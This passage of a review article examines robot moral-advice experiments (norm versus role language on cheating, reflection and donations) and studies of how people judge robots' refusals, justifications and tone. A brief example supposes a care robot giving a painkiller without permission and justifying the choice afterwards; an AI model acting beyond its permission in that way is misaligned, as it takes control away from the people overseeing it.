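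Wen and colleagues count H1 and H3 as partly supported, because the role message did better than the control message once for each. They consider H2, H4 and H5 refuted. They acknowledge that with so many tests, some positive findings could be false. If accuracy in Experiment 4 had been the only test, someone who started with odds of one to five on an effect would now put them at about three to one. But it was the most striking result of sixteen, so a sensible reader would want to see it replicated before believing it.

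### Giving people time to think

Wen, Kim and colleagues tried again in *On Further Reflection... Moral Reflections Enhance Robotic Moral Persuasive Capability*. They used the same counting task and the same norm and role videos with 119 people, but replaced the questionnaire with a reflection exercise they had designed. Half the participants wrote down what they thought of the robot's message, then rated how convincing it was and explained why. They had to spend at least three minutes on each part and type at least 300 characters per answer. The other half went straight to the second passage.

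The researchers predicted in advance that reflection would improve people's work, and that it would do so more after role language than after norm language.

The first prediction held. People who did the reflection exercise made on average 3.64 fewer errors on the second passage than on the first, compared with 0.24 fewer for those who didn't, and the Bayes factor for an effect of reflection was 34.783. The second prediction failed. The Bayes factors were 0.193 for a difference between norm and role language and 0.255 for reflection helping more with one than the other. Both are moderate evidence that the kind of language made no difference.

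Wen and colleagues call this a successful conceptual replication, a repetition that tests the same idea by a different method. The finding about reflection did replicate, but the advantage of role language found in Experiment 4 did not. The simpler explanation of that experiment, that the questionnaire's wording happened to suit the role message, now seems more plausible.

It is also unclear how much the robot contributed, because everyone in the study heard either the norm message or the role message, and no group reflected without one. The exercise may have worked because people thought about their duties, or because writing two careful answers made them expect the researchers to notice careless work. A group that spent the six minutes writing about an unrelated topic would help to separate these explanations, but the study had no such group.

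The researchers then explored what the 60 participants with usable data in the reflection group had written. People wrote more after norm language (about 375 characters on average, against 309), with moderate evidence for the difference. They may also have used more verbs of reflection, but the evidence for that was inconclusive. The prediction that role language makes people reflect more therefore had no more support here than in the 2019 study. Role language clearly led people to use words about roles, and norm language led them to use words about norms. That could show two kinds of reflection, or just that people who have to comment on a message tend to repeat its vocabulary.

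### Rolling a die for money

Counting articles carelessly is a mild offence that gains people little except time. In *Robots as Moral Advisors* (2021), Kim, Wen and colleagues gave people a financial reason to lie. They asked people on Mechanical Turk to roll a virtual die on another website and report the first number. Reporting a one paid 10 cents, and each higher number up to five paid 20 cents more, so a five paid 90 cents. A six paid nothing. The Nao robot told everyone that cheating would leave less money for the next participant.

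The robot then gave some of them advice based on a rule (representing deontology), an identity (virtue ethics) or a role (Confucian role ethics). Earlier research on advice between people had found that warning someone not to be a cheater works better than telling them not to cheat. Kim and colleagues therefore predicted that people would report honestly after identity or role advice but not after rule advice.

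The researchers couldn't see anyone's roll, but about one sixth of honest people should report a five. The table shows how many of the 199 participants in the analysis reported one. The last column is a rough estimate of the share of each group, *c*, who would claim a five whatever they rolled, assuming everyone else was honest. The share *f* who report a five is then *c* + (1 − *c*)/6, which gives *c* = (6*f* − 1)/5.

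| Advice | What the robot said, in paraphrase | Reported a five | Would claim a five whatever they rolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing further | 35% | 22% |
| Rule | Cheating for a bigger bonus is morally wrong | 38% | 25% |
| Identity | Cheating for a bigger bonus will make you a cheater | 48% | 38% |
| Role | A good member of the Mechanical Turk community wouldn't cheat at other members' expense | 43% | 31% |

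All four groups reported too many fives, and none of the three kinds of advice did better than giving no advice. The groups given identity and role advice appeared to do worse, but no group's difference from the control group was statistically significant. Kim and colleagues suggest that rule advice may be relatively better than the other two, but the figures are too uncertain to establish that. The researchers also call the role group's departure from honest reporting significant at *p* = .06, which misses the usual threshold of .05.

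Either the advice or the robot might have caused the poor results. Kim, Wen and colleagues (2021) tried to find out which in a workshop paper. Their study had 663 participants, who got the advice from either a Nao or a human. This time they recorded what each person actually rolled, so they could tell who had lied.

People cheated less when the human gave the role advice than when the human gave none. The odds of cheating were 0.38 times as high. If 30% of people had cheated without advice, for example, about 14% would have cheated with it. None of the robot's advice had a significant effect. The result for the human adviser is the clearest sign in these studies that role language can make people more honest, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.14 to 0.95, so there may be almost no effect. The paper also analyses the human and robot groups separately, and finding an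 effect in only one group doesn't show that the two differ, particularly when that effect only just reaches significance.

*Can robot advisers encourage honesty?* (Kim, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account. Its three studies, with 1,693 participants in total, found no evidence that a robot's advice deterred cheating, whichever ethical theory the advice drew on. Introducing the robot as a machine with moral capacity didn't help. These null results deserve more weight than any single positive result above because the samples were much larger and participants could gain money by lying.

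In these studies, people who saw more moral capacity in the robot were more likely to cheat, a result nobody had predicted. Kim and colleagues interpret this as psychological reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be limiting one's freedom. If they are right, making a robot seem more like a moral authority could make its advice less effective. But the finding is a correlation and still needs a study designed to test it.

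### Asking for donations in person

Nearly all participants in these experiments saw the robot only on a screen, but for *The impact of different ethical frameworks underlying a robot's advice on charitable donations* (2023), Kim, Wen and colleagues brought students at George Mason University into a laboratory. The students typed invoices for 15 minutes to earn nine tickets for a lottery in which at least one participant in ten would win a $50 gift card. A Pepper robot, which has a human-like upper body and a tablet on its chest, then described a real fundraising event for students in difficulty and advised them to donate some of their tickets. The robot shut down before the students decided, so that they could choose in private.

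The robot told about half of the 61 students in the analysis that morality requires everyone to help people in need. It told the others about their responsibilities as members of the university's student community, and said that a friend, or a friend of a friend, might need help. As the researchers predicted, the second message brought in more tickets, with a median donation of seven compared with four.

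The evidence for the difference is weak. The result was *p* = .048 on a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would have given roughly .10. The study had no group without advice, so role language may have increased donations, or the lecture on moral principle may have reduced them.

An unplanned analysis gives some support to the second possibility. The researchers had expected students who felt closer to their fellow students to donate more. Instead, among those who heard about moral principle, students who felt closer to the others gave fewer tickets (a correlation of −0.61). Among those who heard about roles, there was no relationship. Perhaps students who already cared about one another disliked having a robot explain their duty. This explanation would be worth testing, but with about 30 people in each group, a surprising correlation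 can easily arise by chance.

Besides mentioning a role, the role message invited students to imagine a friend in trouble. Charities use the same technique in their appeals without drawing on Confucian ethics. A fairer comparison would have mentioned the friend in both messages, or in neither.

If the result is real, it counts against the prediction about timing, because the students decided a few minutes after hearing the robot. Experiment 4 of the crowdworking study also counts against it. In the experiments on behaviour, only role language showed any advantages, which were few and all appeared within a single session. None of these experiments found the quick advantage that the theory predicted for norm language.

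### Longer contact, other norms and other cultures

The predicted slow effect remains untested. No participant in these experiments came back a week later, and most heard the robot give its moral message only once. Wen and colleagues say that cultivation may take a lifetime. Failing to find it after a few minutes is therefore weak evidence against Confucian ethics, but it also gives a manufacturer no reason to expect a benefit.

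A proper test would take months. Tutoring robots could talk about rules in some classes, about being a good classmate in others, and about neither in a third group. At the end of the year, researchers could compare how often pupils cheated when no robot was in the room. They would also have to test norms other than honesty about a die roll, which concerns strangers the participant will never meet, whereas role ethics is mostly about people who know each other. Mechanical Turk workers may not think of one another as a community.

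*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) is a field study of AI advisers in military decisions. It recommends relying on people's own reflection instead of assuming that isolated prompts from an AI will durably change their moral priorities. The recommendation agrees with the study of reflection, but it isn't wholly independent, because Chad Tossell and Ewart de Visser also worked on the 2024 paper about cheating.

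Culture could matter too. Wen and colleagues suggest that people in East Asia may respond better to role language because they have lived with Confucian ideas, and that Americans may find it more thought-provoking because it is new to them. Either could be true, but together they would explain almost any result, so a study in Seoul or Taipei would need to choose which one to test in advance.

The first die-rolling study is a poor substitute for such research, but it measured the cultural attitudes of its participants, who were all in the United States. Kim and colleagues predicted that role advice would work better on collectivists, who put more weight on the group. They found no significant relationship among the 47 people who heard role advice. As predicted, people who cared more about winning and status claimed larger bonuses overall, but the correlation was weak (0.17).

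The Colorado researchers and their collaborators ran all the direct comparisons of norm and role language described here. To their credit, they published many results that went against their own predictions. A team with no stake in the theory could start by repeating the donation study with more students and a group that gets no advice. This would take a few weeks and require a borrowed robot.

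## How people judge the reasons a robot gives for refusing

In the experiments on cheating, a robot's moral advice had little effect on what people did, but the wording of a refusal can affect what people think of the robot, and perhaps of the act it refuses. Briggs and colleagues treat how a robot should refuse as a separate problem from when it should. Most of the evidence again comes from the Colorado School of Mines, where researchers showed people short videos and asked them to rate what they saw.

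### When a question sounds like consent

Suppose someone tells a robot to punch Sean, and the robot knows two people called Sean. Robots with software like DIARC used to ask which Sean the speaker meant before checking whether punching was allowed. That question suggests the robot might punch someone, even if it never would. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2022) explains this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. Cooperative speakers ask only for information they need, and a robot that would refuse either way doesn't need to know which Sean the speaker meant.

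The earlier paper *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) reports one of the experiments behind the argument for moral rebukes. The 58 participants first rated how permissible it would be for a Pepper robot to knock over a computer in a laboratory, and how permissible the robot would think it was. Half then watched a video of a person telling Pepper to knock over the computer, and the other half watched a video of the person telling it to inspect the computer. In both videos, Pepper asked only which computer the person meant. Everyone then repeated the ratings.

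Ratings of people's own view of the act and of the view they attributed to the robot both rose more in the group that heard the destructive command, by about one standard deviation. The evidence was very strong, with Bayes factors of 310 and 331, respectively.

However, the two groups heard different commands as well as different questions. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that hearing a colleague casually ask the robot to destroy a computer might make the act seem more acceptable, whatever the robot replies.

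The 2022 experiment avoids this problem. All 80 participants watched a man ask Pepper to steal a cash box. Some saw Pepper ask whether he meant the green box or the red one. The others saw it reply that it couldn't steal either box because stealing was forbidden. Those who heard the refusal found the theft less permissible (Bayes factor 18.7) and were much surer that the robot would see it that way too (Bayes factor 12,924). They also rated the robot as more intelligent and its reply as more appropriate.

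Of the four results, the one for people's own view matters most for the worry about norms. It is also the weakest, though still strong. The experiment collected no ratings before the video, so the question may have weakened the norm against stealing, or the refusal may have strengthened it. Either would be a good reason to refuse. It is not known how long the effect lasts or whether it leads anyone to steal more.

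Jackson and Williams also changed DIARC so that it simulates every reading of an ambiguous command before it replies. If someone asks for "the vase" and one of two vases is too fragile to move, the robot says so and fetches the other. It asks for clarification only if two or more readings are permissible and feasible. If none is, it refuses and gives its reasons.

### Four ways to refuse

In the cash-box video, Pepper refused by citing a rule. Wen and colleagues compared other kinds of reasons when they evaluated their 2022 program. They made 16 videos, pairing each of four requests with each of the program's four kinds of reply.

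| Setting and robot's role | Request | Context reason | Role reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, subordinate | Tell Riley to take out the trash | The robot is in the workplace | Riley is its supervisor |
| Exam room, teacher | Give the answer to question 7 | The person is taking an exam | The person is its student |
| Machine shop, teammate | Bring Sam's toolbox | Sam is using it | Sam is its teammate |
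| Conference room, friend | Make sure Alex doesn't find out about a meeting | The information is important to Alex | Alex is its friend |

The robot refused without giving a reason, with either reason alone, or with both. Each of the 120 participants saw each of the four settings and each of the four kinds of reply once, so about 30 people rated each video.

After each video, participants rated the robot's intelligence and how well they understood its decisions. They also rated four kinds of trust: whether the robot seemed reliable, capable, ethical and sincere. For each measure, the table gives one Bayes factor for an overall effect of the kind of reply and another for whether that effect depends on the setting.

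| Measure | Kind of reply matters | Effect depends on setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 14.5 million | 813 |
| Capability | 144 million | 41.6 |
| Ethicality | 5,180 | No evidence |
| Sincerity | 1.36 | 42.3 |
| Understanding | 45 billion | 0.78 |
| Intelligence | 16.8 million | 10.1 |

The effects were moderate in size, which a Bayes factor doesn't measure because it reflects only the strength of the evidence for an effect. On a scale from 0 to 100, reliability ratings averaged about 60 after a bare refusal, 73 after a context reason, 74 after a role reason and 78 after both. Giving either reason or both improved ratings on every measure except sincerity, where only giving both clearly did.

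The averages hide large differences between settings. These are the scores for reliability:

| Robot's role | Bare refusal | Context | Role | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | 57 | 61 | 83 | 78 |
| Teacher | 68 | 83 | 65 | 86 |
| Teammate | 49 | 73 | 69 | 75 |
| Friend | 65 | 76 | 78 | 73 |

For the subordinate, the role reason did much better than the context reason (Bayes factor 206). For the teacher, the context reason did much better than the role reason (Bayes factor 33), which did no better than a refusal with no reason. For the teammate, both kinds of reason helped, and neither was better than the other. For the friend, there was no clear difference between the replies, except that people felt they understood the robot better when it gave a reason.

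A designer who had to choose one kind of reply for every setting would do best to have the robot give both reasons. Giving both was never clearly worse than giving a shorter reason, and it includes the whole norm.

### Why the reasons worked differently

Wen and colleagues rejected the explanation that people are responding to hierarchy, liking a robot that defers to a supervisor and disliking one that uses its authority as a teacher to refuse them. The teacher robot scored very well when it gave both reasons, and that reply appeals to its authority just as much.

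A simpler explanation is that some of the reasons were poor. "I'm in the workplace" doesn't explain why a robot can't pass on a message about the trash, since people often give each other jobs at work. Participants didn't know who Riley was until the robot called Riley its supervisor. In a real office they would already know, so the role reason might help much less. The office result does show that length alone doesn't determine the score, since the context reason was several times as long as the bare refusal and scored hardly any better.

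The requests also differed in how bad they were. Fetching a toolbox isn't obviously wrong, so people needed to hear why the robot wouldn't do it, while most people can see what is wrong with keeping information from Alex. This would explain why a bare refusal did so badly in the machine shop and reasonably well in the conference room. The word "cannot" may also have misled people. The teammate robot that said only that it couldn't bring the toolbox got the study's lowest capability score, 40 out of 100, and some viewers may have thought the toolbox was too heavy for it.

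These results are not evidence for role ethics over norm-based ethics. The clearest result, that people prefer a robot that gives reasons, fits Kantian ethics equally well. The context reasons also don't represent norm-based ethics. They came from the same role norms as the role reasons, with the relationship left out, and none of them was that cheating or taking people's things is wrong. A fair comparison would have included that reason, as the 2019 study of the cheating student did.

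Ethicality was the measure closest to moral competence, and there was no evidence that the kind of reason that scored best on it depended on the robot's role. The differences between roles appeared mainly in how reliable, capable, sincere and intelligent people found the robot.

### What "because you are my student" implies

Wen and colleagues suggest another explanation for why the reason based on the teacher's role did badly. They cite the philosopher David Danks, who argues that to trust someone appropriately, people have to judge how that person would act in other circumstances. If a robot tells a listener that it can't give him the answer because he is its student, he may infer that it would if he weren't. Most people think it is wrong to help someone cheat, whether or not the helper is their teacher. So the robot's refusal may imply that cheating is acceptable with someone else's help.

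This counterfactual problem is serious for role-based speech, and it remains even when the robot is honest. As the canteen example showed, the 2022 program really would give the answer to someone who wasn't its student, so the listener has understood it correctly.

It is less clear that participants were reacting to this. The reply with both reasons also mentions that the listener is the robot's student, so it should raise the same suspicion, yet the robot teacher scored highest for reliability, capability and intelligence when it gave that reply. The role reason alone also leaves out the exam, which the combined reply mentions, so people may have thought the robot was just being unhelpful. An experiment could separate the two explanations by asking participants what the robot would do for a student it didn't teach.

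A robot could avoid the problem by testing its reasons before it speaks. Wen and colleagues call for robots that reason about counterfactuals in this way, though they don't give a procedure. One possibility is to remove each condition in turn and check whether the act would still be wrong:

1. If the robot weren't the student's teacher, giving the answer would still be wrong, so the role isn't the reason to emphasise.
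2. If the exam were over, giving the answer would be fine, so the robot should mention the exam.
3. If Riley weren't the robot's supervisor, passing on the task would be fine, so in the office the robot should mention the role.

This test picks out the reasons that participants preferred in the exam room and the office. It does less well in the machine shop. Taking a toolbox that someone is using would be wrong even if he weren't a teammate, so the test selects the context reason, but participants liked both reasons about equally. The test also needs norms beyond the ones that produced the refusal. A program with only the teacher's rule would get the first step wrong, because without the role it would have no norm against the act.

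### Wrong, or just too difficult

The same problem arises when a robot refuses a bad request because it can't carry it out. If someone wants Bob's backpack in order to break into his laptop, and the robot says only that its arms are too weak, it implies that a stronger robot would help. If it says only that the break-in would be wrong, people may overestimate what it can lift.

Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, asked 97 people which reasons they wanted to hear from a robot refusing an order. Participants watched videos in which a Nao robot stood between a man or woman giving orders and a sleeping victim called Gabbie. The person ordered the robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto her, and the cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee, which made nine conditions. Participants knew from the start that pushing would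 be somewhat challenging for the robot and throwing nearly impossible.

Each person saw three of the nine requests. After each one, they watched four possible refusals and chose the one they preferred. When refusing the coffee request on moral grounds, for example, the robot explained that complying would harm Gabbie and be really wrong. When refusing on grounds of incapacity, it cited its chance of missing.

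| Preferred refusal | Times chosen, out of 291 |
|---|---|
| Moral reason only | 132 |
| Moral reason and incapacity | 126 |
| No reason | 20 |
| Incapacity only | 13 |

People wanted a moral reason in 89% of cases, and they split almost evenly over whether the robot should add that it would probably miss. Hanson and colleagues had expected the choice might depend on how wrong or how difficult the act was, but it depended on neither. The Bayes factors for both were around 0.00013, so the data were thousands of times as probable if severity and difficulty made no difference than if they did.

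One participant objected that the robot's "ability to throw things should not be the decisive factor", which expresses the counterfactual worry. Others thought hearing about the robot's limits would stop people from asking again or help them know what it could do. But participants had already read about those limits, so they learned little from the reason of incapacity, and it might be more popular with people who hadn't. Participants also thought even the requests with an empty cup were fairly wrong (4.7 out of 7 on average), so the study provides little evidence about requests that most people would consider harmless.

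These moral reasons are much closer to norm language than anything in the 2022 evaluation, because the robot says outright that the act is wrong. None of the refusals mentioned a role. A nurse robot might have said that it was there to look after Gabbie, but nobody knows whether participants would have preferred that.

### Justifications and blame

Bertram Malle and Elizabeth Phillips studied robots that face moral dilemmas, in which both acting and not acting may break a norm. According to Hanson and colleagues' summary of this 2023 work, a robot that justified its choice with normative principles kept people's trust and received less blame. A correct explanation of what caused the choice didn't have the same effect.

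The care robot that gives a painkiller without permission could tell its supervisor that the wireless connection was down. This is true and explains what happened, but not what the robot was trying to protect. The robot could explain that by saying that the patient was in severe pain and that relieving her mattered more than the rule about permission.

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments on the same distinction with 3,596 people, far more than in any of the studies of refusals. Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored trust more than mere explanations, even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice. People seem to have blamed the robot for the particular act but still considered it generally competent to make such decisions.

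This work concerns robots that explain their own controversial choices, while a robot that refuses to help someone cheat has usually done nothing controversial. But the work fits the finding that people want moral reasons, and it gives designers some guidance about roles. "Riley is my supervisor" is a fact about the office that becomes a justification when the robot adds that a good subordinate doesn't give orders to a supervisor, as the robot in the 2022 videos did. A role may therefore justify a refusal as well as a general norm does, provided the robot states the duty and the listener accepts it.

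If a good justification restores trust even among people who disagree with the act, it could also restore trust in a robot that chose badly but explains itself well. This risk is a particular concern with language models, which can produce a fluent moral reason for almost anything.

### Matching the tone to the offence

A robot can give the right reason for refusing and still offend people with its tone. In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) argued that robots need to phrase refusals carefully and with suitable politeness. They found that people viewed a robot less favourably when the harshness of its reply didn't match the severity of the offence.

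Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, tried to put this balance into a formula. It uses the idea of face, the public image that people want to protect. The value of a reply is its moral benefit minus its social cost:

moral benefit = sum over everyone present of |*S*ₐ − *S*ᵢ| − |*S*ₐ − *S*꜀|

social cost = sum over everyone present of *I* × *F*

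*S*ₐ is how serious the offence really is, *S*ᵢ is how serious that person thinks it is, and *S*꜀ is how serious the reply makes it sound. A reply therefore does good if it brings people's opinions closer to the truth. *F* is the threat to the offender's face, and *I* is how much the offender cares about looking good in front of that person.

In an invented example, a man insults a colleague. The offence has a severity of 6, but he thinks it is only a 2. A firm reply from the robot conveys a severity of 6 and has a face threat of 3, a gentle one conveys 4 and has a face threat of 2, and silence conveys 0 and has a face threat of 0. In the first case, he is alone with the robot, and *I* is 1. In the second, his manager is also there. She already knows the offence is a 6, and *I* is 4 for her.

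| Reply | Value when he is alone | Value with his manager present |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 − 15 = −11 |
| Gentle | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Silence | −2 − 0 = −2 | −8 − 0 = −8 |

By these values, the robot should be firm in private but say nothing in front of the manager, and its silence would teach everyone in the room a bad lesson. Wen and Williams suggest adding a penalty of β|*S*ₐ − *S*꜀| for each person when the robot makes an offence sound more or less serious than it is. If β is 1, the values with the manager present become −11, −14 and −20, and the firm reply has the highest value. The decision therefore depends on β, which somebody has to choose. Wen and Williams suggest that it might be higher for a teacher robot than for a tour guide.

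The formula leaves out the insulted colleague, who might welcome the robot's support or prefer to defend herself. It also counts all embarrassment as harmful, whereas the Confucian argument for rebukes is that some shame is good for people. And it adds the same amount for each extra person watching, though losing face in front of 112 people is hardly worse than in front of 102.

Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don't Ask Such Things* (2026), tested the tone of refusals on 200 people, after an earlier laboratory study with only 31 students. Participants watched videos in which a worker named Riley makes improper requests to a robot while a teammate, Sam, is out of the room. Riley asks it to tamper with the codes for their pay, help cheat on their task, join in bullying Sam, or play a prank on Sam. The robot replies in one of four styles. The blunt and formal styles are both direct, but in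 the formal style the robot also apologizes or defers to rules. The familiar style is informal and may use terms of endearment or mention belonging to the same group. The hinting style only implies disapproval.

| Style | Appropriate (1–7) | Likely to be effective (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 5.76 | 5.17 |
| Formal | 6.14 | 5.13 |
| Familiar | 5.24 | 4.63 |
| Hinting | 5.14 | 4.05 |

The direct styles did better on both measures, and the evidence was very strong, with Bayes factors in the trillions or higher. Mott and colleagues take this as support for "bounded proportionality", the idea that a robot should match its harshness to the offence but always speak directly. They recommend the blunt style for offences with material consequences and the formal style for social ones.

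The results support speaking directly much more strongly than matching the harshness of the reply to the severity of the offence. If people wanted harsher replies to worse offences, the best style should have changed with the request. The laboratory study found some evidence of this, but the larger one did not. The data on how well the tone fitted the offence were about 22 times as probable if style had the same effect for every request as if its effect varied. On these figures, a designer would lose little by using the formal style for every request, since it was as effective as the blunt style and people found it more appropriate. Mott and colleagues suggest that their four requests may not have covered a wide enough range of severity.

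The poor result for the familiar style suggests that robots should be careful when talking about friendship. "A good friend wouldn't do that" could easily sound like an appeal to closeness that the listener doesn't feel. But the familiar style combined several features, and the friend robot in the 2022 evaluation spoke quite formally, so people may dislike the endearments rather than the mention of a relationship.

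Participants also wrote what else they would want to know about such a robot in a real workplace. About 20 asked what data it would collect and who would see it, including whether it would report Riley to anyone. Another 16 were concerned about its authority over the workers. A refusal that sounds tactful from a teammate may sound like a threat if the robot reports to the manager, and the robot would have to disclose that it does so for its stated role to be honest.
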